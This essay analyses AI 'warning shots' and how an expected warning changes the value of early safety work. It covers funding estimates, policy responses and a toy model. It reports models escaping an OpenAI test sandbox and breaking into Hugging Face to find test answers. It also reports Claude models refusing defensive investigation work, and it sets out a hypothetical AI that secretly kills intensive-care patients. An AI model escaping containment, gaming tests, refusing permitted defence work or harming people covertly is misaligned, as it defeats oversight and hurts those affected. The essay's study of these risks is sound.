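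So far AI has improved over years rather than hours, and there have been many smaller alarms. Yudkowsky doubts that they will do much good. He and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they recall that people used to say the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have now done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the world mostly ignored it.

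They also argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would give no warning because it would win at the first attempt. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to design a deadly virus, AI companies might say that the real danger is bad users, and that they must hurry to build better AI to stop the next pandemic.

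Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. They contrast this with the American invasion of Iraq after the September 2001 attacks. Iraq had little to do with them, but some officials already wanted to topple its government and were ready to use the opportunity. An AI disaster might lead to strict limits on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government already wanted them.

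Others who want to halt AI development have listed what would make a warning event useful. It must come early enough, and people must feel its effects, find it surprising and blame AI for it. They must also turn against further development, rather than demand more AI as a defence. In cyberattacks, disruption to daily life seems to matter more than how advanced the attack is. A 2015 attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security world. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, damaged no equipment, but it caused queues at petrol stations and the White House got involved.

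The need for surprise is awkward for early actors because if they spend ten years predicting an event, fewer people will be surprised when it happens, although more will know what caused it.

A more hopeful view is that concern can keep growing without a disaster. Politicians could usually wait for a flood or an oil spill before acting because their own lives were not at risk, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one, although they used that understanding to build the bomb.

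### The field before the summer of 2026

The events of 2023 support the hopeful view, at least at first. No disaster happened that year. In March OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a much more capable model, and eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a charity, published an open letter calling for a pause. In May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. By November President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety.

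Some of this faded quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, but Alexander Berger, who runs the funder Coefficient Giving, said they have struggled to keep their staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

The number of people working full time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year. These counts are probably too low because they leave out dozens of organisations. Technical research grew from 300 people to 600, while policy and other non-technical work grew from 100 to 500. We would expect this difference if the attention of 2023 had made governments more receptive to this work, though we can't prove this from the counts.

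Many people who worked on AI's present harms, such as biased software and surveillance, feared that talk of extinction would displace them. There is little sign that it did. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But interest in AI was rising fast enough for both these groups and people working on extinction risk to gain, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if interest stopped growing.

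Money has grown faster than staff. These are rough estimates from around July 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder of AI safety work | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Smaller funders | 26 | 50 |
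| Total | 551 | 1,780 |

The totals count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. But if they are roughly right, funding more than tripled from 2025 to 2026. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2026 would achieve about a third of what it achieved in 2025. Skilled people probably became more valuable, because they were scarcer than money.

The early actors also helped to create some of the later ones. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide most of Coefficient's money, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. All three companies employ safety researchers and build the systems those researchers worry about. Crowding in is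 good for an early actor only if the newcomers make the problem smaller, and nobody can yet say whether these companies have.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computers, with certain safeguards turned off. Around 9 July the models escaped the closed system meant to contain them. They worked out that Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

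Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and made it public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. According to Forlini (2026), OpenAI staff found signs of the escape only that weekend, and the company admitted on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. The attack seems to have been only a means to a high score. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

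*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the incident as the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely on their own, and calls it a "clear warning shot".

Anthropic soon reported four similar cases, in which its Claude models had entered outsiders' systems without permission during tests, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

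By the conditions above, the Hugging Face incident was a mixed warning. Nobody could deny that AI was responsible, because the developer said so. But the incident caused no disruption like queues at petrol stations, and most people would never have known about it without the news. It didn't surprise experts either. Vinh Nguyen, who spent decades working in American national security, told Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, that specialists had expected such an event but hadn't known where or when it would happen.

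### Five months of responses

OpenAI reacted first. It accepted stricter controls on its research systems even though they slowed its work, shut down the unreleased model involved, and asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

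Amodei went further on 12 September. He called for the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic that its employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed that development should slow. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The Speaker of the House said that Congress couldn't rush AI laws, and its members were about to leave until after the November elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

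On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and sets no standard method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to some extent, how it is tested.

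On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces stricter controls on its research | Company policy |
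| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing unless it passes |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing |
| 3 September | Two members of Congress announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Nothing unless it passes |
| 9 September | House members announce the Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing unless it passes |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and offers access to evaluators | Company policy |
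| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary promises |
| 4 October | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | A report within 120 days |
| October | Coefficient gives $22.7 million to the research group Epoch AI | Money |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes a law, and Anthropic delays its next model | Company policy |

Amodei's proposals of 30 November are the most detailed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the law should require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself and to tie the pace of development to progress on safety. The government could block a model that failed its tests, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

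Anthropic has started to apply a weaker version to itself. It plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow, and delayed the start of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks. The staff moves involve more than a tenth as many people as worked on AI safety in 2025, although some of the reassigned staff will be protecting the company's secrets from theft.

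Outsiders can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, but a delay in a race like this probably puts it at some disadvantage, so it is better evidence of concern than another essay. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some thought them too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has written a bill for one with Senator Bernie Sanders.

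Almost everything in the table is a promise, a proposal or a company's decision about itself, which the company can reverse. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law. But five months is a short time for a legislature, as the long wait for NASA's asteroid funding showed.

### What was already on its way

Several of the actors in the table had made their plans before July, so the table does not show that the incident brought them all in.

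Funding was already growing. Longview directed about $177 million to AI safety in the first half of 2026, almost three times its total for 2025. In March the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, said it would spend at least $1 billion that year on causes that include making society safer from AI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) compares this with the $7.6 million the foundation gave away in 2024. The increase is mainly due to the foundation's share of OpenAI, which had become worth around $130 billion.

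On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar gift in February, so the timing alone doesn't show that the July gift was a response to the attack.

Policy ideas were also available. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrayed politicians as slow. He wanted the government to test advanced models for several dangers, including loss of control, and to be able to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That month the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) was already criticising the details of another plan for compulsory government tests. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on advanced AI, and Trump had issued an executive order with a voluntary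 scheme for models that companies planned to release.

The toughest federal action of the year seems to have been unrelated to the incident. The government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its most powerful models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Officials acted because of what the models could do, and the suspension almost certainly began before Hugging Face disclosed anything, since Anthropic's models were back by 26 July.

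Growing capabilities are also the strongest rival explanation for the rest of the response. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the new interest in a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in AI capabilities. Notebookcheck reports that the employees who signed the July letter gave a similar reason, writing that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research.

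This explanation is hard to separate from the incident because more capable models also cause more incidents. Even if OpenAI's models had stayed inside their test, AI would have kept improving, and many of the same people would probably have become alarmed by the autumn.

Fear of unemployment explains some of the money. In May the OpenAI Foundation set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to Al Bayan's *300 مليار دولار.. لماذا يتجه عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى الأعمال الخيرية؟*. Amodei's June proposals included wage insurance and a larger safety net. Much of the money in the headline totals pays for work on problems other than existential risk, so a donor who relied on those totals might underestimate how neglected existential risk is.

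Commercial interest is harder to judge, and a company that wants rules for selfish reasons may still be right that they are needed. Amodei openly describes a strategy of using Anthropic's reputation for safety to attract recruits and customers, which pushes rivals to copy the company. He also wants to stop shipments of advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Hendrix reports that many observers thought OpenAI was playing up the power of its models to distract from its own mistakes. Trump made the opposite point when he asked who had ever seen the leaders of an industry call for rules that would bankrupt them.

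The incident's clearest effects are in the details of what policymakers proposed and said. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited it by name. The White House Accord asks companies to make sure that their models don't hack into other systems, and Infosecurity Magazine connects this clause with the summer's disclosures. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen pointed to OpenAI's escaped models when he demanded that the company withdraw its newest model if it couldn't guarantee safety, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

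It may also have moved attention from the models that companies sell to those they use privately. Anthropic had long supported compulsory risk assessments for commercial releases, but by November Amodei wanted them to also cover models used inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested internally, and one was never meant for release. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the three state laws, and there was no federal duty to report it. OpenAI may therefore have been free to say nothing, a gap in the law that few politicians had noticed.

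It is unclear whether the incident prompted the 23 July bill. The bill would require AI companies to keep a way to shut their systems down, which sounds like a direct response, but its sponsors introduced it only a week after Hugging Face's first announcement and may well have started writing it earlier.

On this evidence, the incident sped up and redirected actors who were already coming, but it doesn't seem to have brought in many others.

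### Hackers or extinction?

For an early actor worried about extinction, it also matters what the newcomers are trying to prevent, and most of what they have agreed to do concerns cybersecurity. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a standards agency write guidelines for identifying and tracking AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without supervision. The Super Intelligence Force will review how the government finds out about AI-related hacks and other failures, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

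Some have responded by calling for more AI, as those who doubted the value of warnings had feared. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with Anthropic's models, the models refused much of the work because of their safety rules, so its staff used a Chinese model instead. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its own models for defence. Hugging Face's chief executive said that the incident showed the need for "broad access to AI for every defender". That is a reasonable lesson about hackers, but broader access does nothing to slow the development of an AI that nobody could control, and may speed it up by increasing demand for powerful models.

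Clayton's view is more worrying for anyone who fears a race. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he said "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would make the country better able to deal with AI's dangers. Governments reasoned similarly about the atomic bomb. A government that enters a field because it recognizes a technology's power may decide to build it faster.

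Still, some security measures also protect against more dangerous behavior. A model that escapes from a test to seize power has to get past the same measures as one that escapes to cheat, and a company that learns to detect the cheating model has a better chance of detecting the power-seeking one. The accord's outside auditors are supposed to check that companies monitor their models' alignment (whether the models pursue the goals people intended) as well as their hacking skills. But a much more capable model might get around measures that stopped a weaker one, which is the weakness Shah identified in learning from small failures.

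A few of the newer proposals deal with existential risk directly. Amodei's waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow, and the July letter was about the same danger. Casar and Sanders want to ban superintelligence. By the end of November, the only changes these proposals had made to what any company did were Anthropic's 14-day trial and six-week delay. Work on the most extreme risks was therefore still much more neglected than the number of new actors suggests.

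Cooperation with China is the other test of whether the newcomers are taking the larger danger seriously, since no country can slow the whole field alone. In July Nguyen said that China and the United States wouldn't agree on anything until a major incident forced them to. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This was a more limited agreement than he had in mind, but more than he expected without a disaster. Within weeks Trump said he didn't want to work with China's leader on governing AI.

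### What has become of the early groups?

The early groups have gained a great deal from the newcomers so far. When OpenAI needed outsiders to examine its models' behaviour, it called on Redwood, which had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger told Smith that groups like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without charitable money. He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to see who else would have paid for them, as governments were struggling to staff their own institutes. If he is right, this is a good example of preparatory work, because OpenAI couldn't have created an independent group with years of experience in the week it would take to hire more engineers.

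Their funding has grown as well. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, reports in *Funders* that Coefficient gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient's spending was already rising before July, so the incident may have had little to do with the second grant.

There is less evidence about staff. Coefficient lost Jacob Trefethen to the OpenAI Foundation, but he went to run its work on diseases. Anthropic's extra safety staff are coming from its other teams. Larger losses may come if governments start hiring. Berger would welcome some of them because he hopes people trained with charitable money will go on to work for regulators.

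Skilled testers would certainly be useful in government. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that under the June plan, a company could release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline. The testers couldn't block a release even if they finished. The value of a compulsory test of that kind depends on the skill of the people who run it, so an early actor who trains ten good testers might do more than one who persuades Congress to add more rules. But if those ten people left independent groups that had no one to replace them, the groups could be short of testers.

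Later actors seem most likely to displace early ones in influence. Coefficient provided about 73% of the money in the 2025 estimates, but its share is expected to fall to about 56% in 2026, even as its own giving more than doubles. Its share could fall much further. Stripe's Nan Ransohoff estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would soon have about $370 billion for charity. If they gave away a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion, though only some of it would go to AI safety.

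*AI safety philanthropic capital* puts the safety share at about $6.8 billion a year in its central case, around twelve times the 2025 total. All of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation's shares and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. The estimate depends on guesses about how fast the foundation and the founders will sell their shares and what they will fund. The founders' promises to give are not legally binding.

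If even a fraction of this arrives, the groups that check AI companies will depend largely on people who got rich from those companies. A researcher may hesitate to publish an embarrassing report on Anthropic if half the donors in the field own its shares, even if no donor makes a threat. Safety groups could drift, as the NAACP did, towards problems that their donors find comfortable.

The Next Web also argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on how much AI companies are worth. A warning event could therefore cut safety funding when it was most needed. If an AI disaster turned customers and investors against the industry, the companies' shares would fall, and so would the budgets of groups trying to prevent another disaster. Early groups could protect themselves by keeping some donors with no stake in AI and saving part of the new money.

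## How does an expected warning change what early work is worth?

The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and seems to have brought in few new actors, but a larger AI disaster might bring in many. If early actors expect such a warning to make governments take over most of the work soon, it may make sense to leave that work to governments and prepare for their arrival. But if the warning never comes, nobody will have done the work.

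A small model shows how much depends on this expectation. It is only an illustration, with round numbers that are not estimates of anything.

Let x be the total work people do on a danger before it arrives, and let the chance of getting through safely be k·ln(x), the same logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed. Early actors do 10 units of work in any case. There is a 70% chance that a warning comes in time, in which case governments add 190 units and the total rises to 200. Otherwise, nobody else joins in.

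The constant k sets how much difference work makes. If k is 0.1, humanity's chance of getting through is 23% if there is no warning and 53% if there is one.

Suppose an early actor adds one more unit of substitute work, the kind governments would do themselves. An extra unit adds about k/x to the chance of success, so on average it is worth

k × (0.3/10 + 0.7/200) = 0.0335k,

or about a third of a percentage point. If nobody else would ever enter, the same unit would be worth 0.1k, a full percentage point. The prospect of help therefore removes two-thirds of its value.

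About 90% of the remaining value lies in the case without a warning, even though it has only a 30% chance of happening. Someone doing substitute work should therefore choose it largely as if no warning will come. A project that was 20% more useful without a warning, but useless after one, would be worth 0.036k, slightly more than the ordinary unit.

A useful warning about AI might never come, because progress might be too sudden or a dangerous model might hide its aims. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh adds a third possibility, that dangers build up slowly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks reduced their cash reserves for decades, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Society could come to depend on fragile AI systems in the same way. In any of these cases, governments might not pass strict new laws, so a safety method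 would have to be cheap enough for companies to adopt by choice.

The model assumes that the danger is equally hard to prevent whether or not a warning occurs. If AI causes no alarming accidents because it is easier to control than people feared, extra work in that case is worth less than the model implies.

It also assumes that governments add 190 units whatever the early actors have done. If governments instead stopped once the total reached 200, an early unit would achieve nothing after a warning, but its average value would fall only from 0.0335k to 0.03k.

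### Getting ready for later actors

Preparatory work is most useful when the warning does come. Suppose one unit of it makes the governments' 190 units g per cent more effective. That is like adding 1.9g units of work after a warning, so on average it is worth

k × 0.7 × 1.9g/200 = 0.00665gk.

This is more than the value of substitute work once g exceeds about 5.

A 5% improvement is quite a lot to expect from one unit, which is a tenth of everything the early actors do. If their 10 units stood for the roughly 1,100 people who worked full time on AI safety in 2025, 110 of them would have to make the whole government effort 5% more effective. That seems possible if officials would otherwise start with no plan and few staff who understood the subject. If the chance that officials would use the work were only one in three, it would have to make their effort about 15% more effective when they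 did.

Some of those 110 people could draft a law and look for its loopholes before a legislature has to vote on it in a hurry. Others could test ways of monitoring AI models, or train the inspectors a new agency would need. A few could get to know ministers and officials, who are more likely to call someone they already trust when something goes wrong. Campaigners have also suggested deciding in advance who will explain an incident to the public and who will brief politicians in the first 72 hours.

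*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is doing this preparation, and that it may be valuable because the response to a warning is so hard to predict. Governments would need little help if they were sure to respond well, and help would be wasted if they were sure to respond badly. The essay also quotes Amodei, who said that much stronger rules would require clearer evidence of imminent danger and enough detail about the danger to write rules that work. An accident can provide the evidence, but the detail may take years of earlier research.

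Some evidence suggests that people use plans that are ready. Carter's study of Soviet weapons helped Congress act within months. Another example comes from British medicine. When a new strain of influenza spread in 2009, researchers quickly began several studies, but inviting proposals, choosing among them and arranging funding took so long that some results came too late to help patients much. According to Oxford Population Health's *Hibernating studies*, the National Institute for Health Research then paid for eight studies in advance, on subjects from vaccination to deciding which patients to treat first. Researchers kept them on standby for the next pandemic.

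When COVID-19 arrived, researchers started most of these studies, although the studies were planned for influenza. One could not begin because it needed samples from a national health survey that had suspended its fieldwork. Most other researchers had to design new studies while the virus was spreading. People can therefore adapt a plan to a different emergency, but this evidence doesn't measure how many lives the head start saved.

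But a plan doesn't guarantee action, as the White House's unfunded pandemic plan of 2021 showed.

Other early actors may also neglect preparation, in which case someone else would be less likely to have done it. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how to respond when prevention fails. A company that builds the capacity to respond pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. Mengesha recommends that companies and governments make commitments in advance, agree on common procedures and set up a permanent forum for coordination, as the nuclear industry and health agencies have done.

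China has almost the opposite gap. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending their general emergency system to advanced AI. The system has phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery, and the authorities were still working out the details of the first two. The paper suggests borrowing from the policies of AI companies, which test models for dangerous abilities before release and specify in advance what safeguards each level of danger requires. If a test showed that a model could break into a bank without help, for example, officials could follow an agreed plan instead of having to devise one at the time.

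Preparation can also make governments more likely to respond at all. In the model, a government response raises the value of k·ln(x) by k·ln(20), or about 3k. Each percentage point added to the chance of a response is therefore worth about 0.03k, so a unit of work that adds 1.1 points is worth as much as a unit of substitute work.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, writes in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that ChatGPT led her to quit her job and start campaigning because she had already thought carefully about what it would mean if a computer could talk. She believes the benefit of a warning is proportional to the work people have done beforehand to help others understand it. That is probably too strict, since some events frighten people without any explanation, but people who are merely frightened may not know what to ask for.

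### When is each kind of work better?

The answer changes a great deal with the chance of a warning and the size of the response.

| Chance of a warning in time | Total work after a warning | Value of a unit of substitute work | How much a unit of preparatory work must improve the later effort to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 0.087k | Over 60% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.081k | Over 40% |
| 70% | 30 | 0.053k | 11% |
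| 70% | 200 | 0.034k | 5% |
| 90% | 30 | 0.040k | 7% |
| 90% | 200 | 0.015k | 2% |

If a warning is unlikely, substitute work keeps most of its value, and preparation would have to be extraordinarily effective to be worth more. If a warning is nearly certain and the response will be huge, improving that response even slightly is worth more than doing more of the same work early.

A total of 30 may be more realistic than 200. According to *Warning shots*, the yearly budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959, two years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Funding for AI safety also roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026. NASA's spending on asteroid defence grew far more, but it took a decade.

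The table compares one unit of work with another, so early actors can't use it to decide how to divide all their time. The first good draft of a law is worth much more than the tenth. Someone who thinks a warning is 70% likely might therefore put a lot of work into preparation at first, then return to substitute work once the obvious plans exist.

### The thermostat argument

So far we have assumed that the chance of a warning is fixed. But safety work makes warnings less likely by preventing accidents, which are a major source of them. Since the Hugging Face incident, some people in AI safety have argued that this makes much of the work less valuable than it looks.

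They start by arguing that AI companies have a selfish reason to pay for safety, since an accident can lead to lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost customers. A company that cares only about profit will keep paying until another dollar on safety earns no more than another dollar on making its models more capable. Suppose a charity then pays researchers to stop a model from deleting customers' files. The company would have fixed this itself, so the charity has mainly saved it money, which it may spend on competing with its rivals.

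Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, similarly warned governments and charities that public money might simply replace what companies would have spent. They pointed out that making a model do what its developer intends also makes it more useful, so companies already have a strong reason to work on this. They recommended looking for work that reduces the risk of serious accidents or misuse by much more than it improves the product.

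Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped to make chatbots commercially successful, may be an example of replacement. In the discussion of Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant thought that even without the early work, others, such as the team that built ChatGPT, would probably have used RLHF or found something equally good. The participant thought the best argument against the early work was that researchers could have left it to others and meanwhile studied methods that worked better on smaller models.

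The other half of the argument is that public alarm may work like a thermostat. An accident alarms companies, voters and governments, who demand more safety work. Accidents then become rarer, people relax, and the effort falls again. If a charity pays for work that makes accidents rarer, people may relax sooner, leaving the total effort about where it would have been. People may relax while AI is still far from safe, because an AI that hides its real aims won't alarm anyone.

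In the original model, losing a warning means losing the governments' contribution, which is worth 3k, while a unit of substitute work is worth only 0.0335k. A unit that also lowers the chance of a warning by about 1.1 percentage points therefore has no net value, and one that lowers it by more does harm.

That is a low threshold. Suppose the 70% chance of a warning comes from ten possible accidents, each with an independent 11% chance of bringing governments in. Preventing one of them for certain would lower the overall chance by nearly four points, to about 66%, and the loss would be more than three times what the unit of work was worth. If a warning would raise the total only to 30, the threshold would be about 4.9 points, so preventing that accident would be just about worthwhile.

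The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related argument about bans on dangerous AI research. In their example, an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety method stops it. Nobody sees any reason for a ban, so companies keep improving their models. By 2040 they have one that can get around the method and kill everyone. In this scenario, humanity might have been better off if the AI had destroyed the city and people had then banned the research.

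Guest and colleagues gave a much milder real example. In 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that threatened some users. Microsoft could apparently have used existing training methods to reduce its obvious misbehavior. Guest and colleagues thought it might have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the episode made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm. The same methods might not have worked on more capable models, so a well-behaved chatbot could have given people a false sense of security.

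They also describe how partial safety work can backfire even when it doesn't affect public alarm. Suppose a model would earn a company $10 billion, while a disaster would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The company expects to gain from releasing the model if the chance of disaster is below 50%. Counting everyone's losses, the release is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 4.5%. Safety work that lowers the chance from 60% to 40% would persuade the company to release a model it should have withheld. Guest and colleagues suggest a licensing system that would let regulators block the release. Early actors could draft this kind of law in advance.

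### How far its supporters take it

Proponents of the thermostat argument don't conclude that early actors should stop working on safety. They expect the harm from preventing warnings to be small, partly because others might do the same work anyway. An early accident might also lead to safety work that prevents a larger and more useful warning later. They accept that public alarm is a poor thermostat because it can come late and lead to too much or too little action.

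They also think it matters who does safety work inside AI companies. Someone who cares about extinction may look for a hidden problem that a colleague would be content to cover up as long as the model passed its tests. Some companies may also spend more on safety than is profitable.

The argument applies only while AI is too weak to take over the world. Supporters divide the future into three periods. In the first, AI couldn't take over even if nobody tried to contain it. In the second, it could take over unless people used strong controls, such as close monitoring and limits on what it can access. In the third, no controls would be enough, and safety would depend on whether the AI's own goals were acceptable. Ideally, companies would have controls ready but not use them until the second period, when a failure might be a catastrophe rather than a warning. Supporters admit they don't know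 when that period will begin, and that it could be soon.

They much prefer work that prevents few warning events, such as ambitious research on making far more capable AI safe, and ways for countries to check that others are obeying a treaty. They also recommend campaigning for better policies. Companies might respond by spending more on lobbying, offsetting some of the benefit, but this would at least cost them money, and the public may not trust them.

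The two halves of the argument partly conflict, because work that is completely redundant can't also suppress warnings. If a company would have prevented the same accident anyway, the charity's work doesn't change the number of warnings. The work prevents a warning only if it makes AI safer than it would otherwise have been.

### Why the argument may be wrong

The model counts only the final chance of success, so an accident that kills thousands of people doesn't count as a loss. Including those deaths doesn't fix the problem. With k at 0.1, a warning raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. If failure would kill all eight billion people, that increase saves 2.4 billion lives on average, so the calculation would still favour allowing almost any smaller disaster. We should distrust a model that favours accepting a billion certain deaths because of a guess about how politicians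 will react.

Its most doubtful assumption is that an accident will bring a useful response. In the earlier chain of six steps, only about one event in four brought one. If the same rate held for AI accidents, a unit of safety work could lower the chance of an accident by more than four percentage points before the work lost all its value.

Elmore describes how an accident could go unrecognised. Suppose an AI that runs intensive care machines decides to let thousands of patients die to save money and reduce suffering. It uses different methods in different hospitals, so one blames a power cut and another a faulty update. Some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest, and the AI industry disputes the findings. Some people question whether the patients should have been on life support at all.

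Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues going mad but don't realise that mercury is poisoning them. More cases of madness wouldn't help much unless someone worked out the cause.

Near misses are even easier to dismiss. In a comment that a reader posted under Elmore's essay, the writer Gwern argues that people must infer, rather than observe, that an event is a warning. An early attempt by an AI to manipulate someone may look clumsy and funny, as many of Sydney's threats did. The company fixes the obvious fault, and people get used to the behaviour and take the lack of a disaster as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

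Severe harm may not be enough to make governments act either. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments still spend little on preventing the next pandemic. And if an AI accident led governments to build powerful AI faster, preventing the accident would be good even if we judged it only by its effect as a warning.

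A warning alarming enough to produce a ban may also be too severe for people to recover from. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred raise this problem in *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply to Cappelen and colleagues. In the model, though, an accident would need about a 56% chance of destroying humanity before its expected benefit as a warning disappeared. The greater problem is that a useful warning may never come, in which case allowing accidents achieves nothing and early safety work is most valuable.

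Preventing small accidents can also teach people how to prevent large ones. A company that had kept its controls switched off might find that its staff didn't know how to use them, or that the controls failed in ways nobody had noticed. If a unit of safety work also taught people enough to make the later government effort 5% more effective, its value in the model would double. The work could then lower the chance of a warning by about 2.2 percentage points before its net value reached zero.

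Accidents also show engineers how systems fail. Another commenter on Elmore's essay compares AI to aviation, where investigators study each crash to prevent the next one. In this view, those lessons matter more than public alarm. But investigators can learn from the crashes that happen without needing more of them. AI researchers can also provoke dangerous behaviour in a closed test, where a failure should hurt nobody, although OpenAI's test in July didn't stay closed.

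### Using accidents without allowing them

Most people would object to letting an accident happen even if they thought it would help. Vredenburgh considers a regulator who enforces safety rules loosely because an accident might win support for a ban. The regulator intends the victims' suffering to produce a political result, so it seems to treat them as a mere means of helping others. Some ethical theories would judge the regulator less harshly if it loosened the rules to promote economic growth and accidents were an unintended side effect. In that case, though, nobody is aiming for an accident of the right size, and whether one happens is largely luck.

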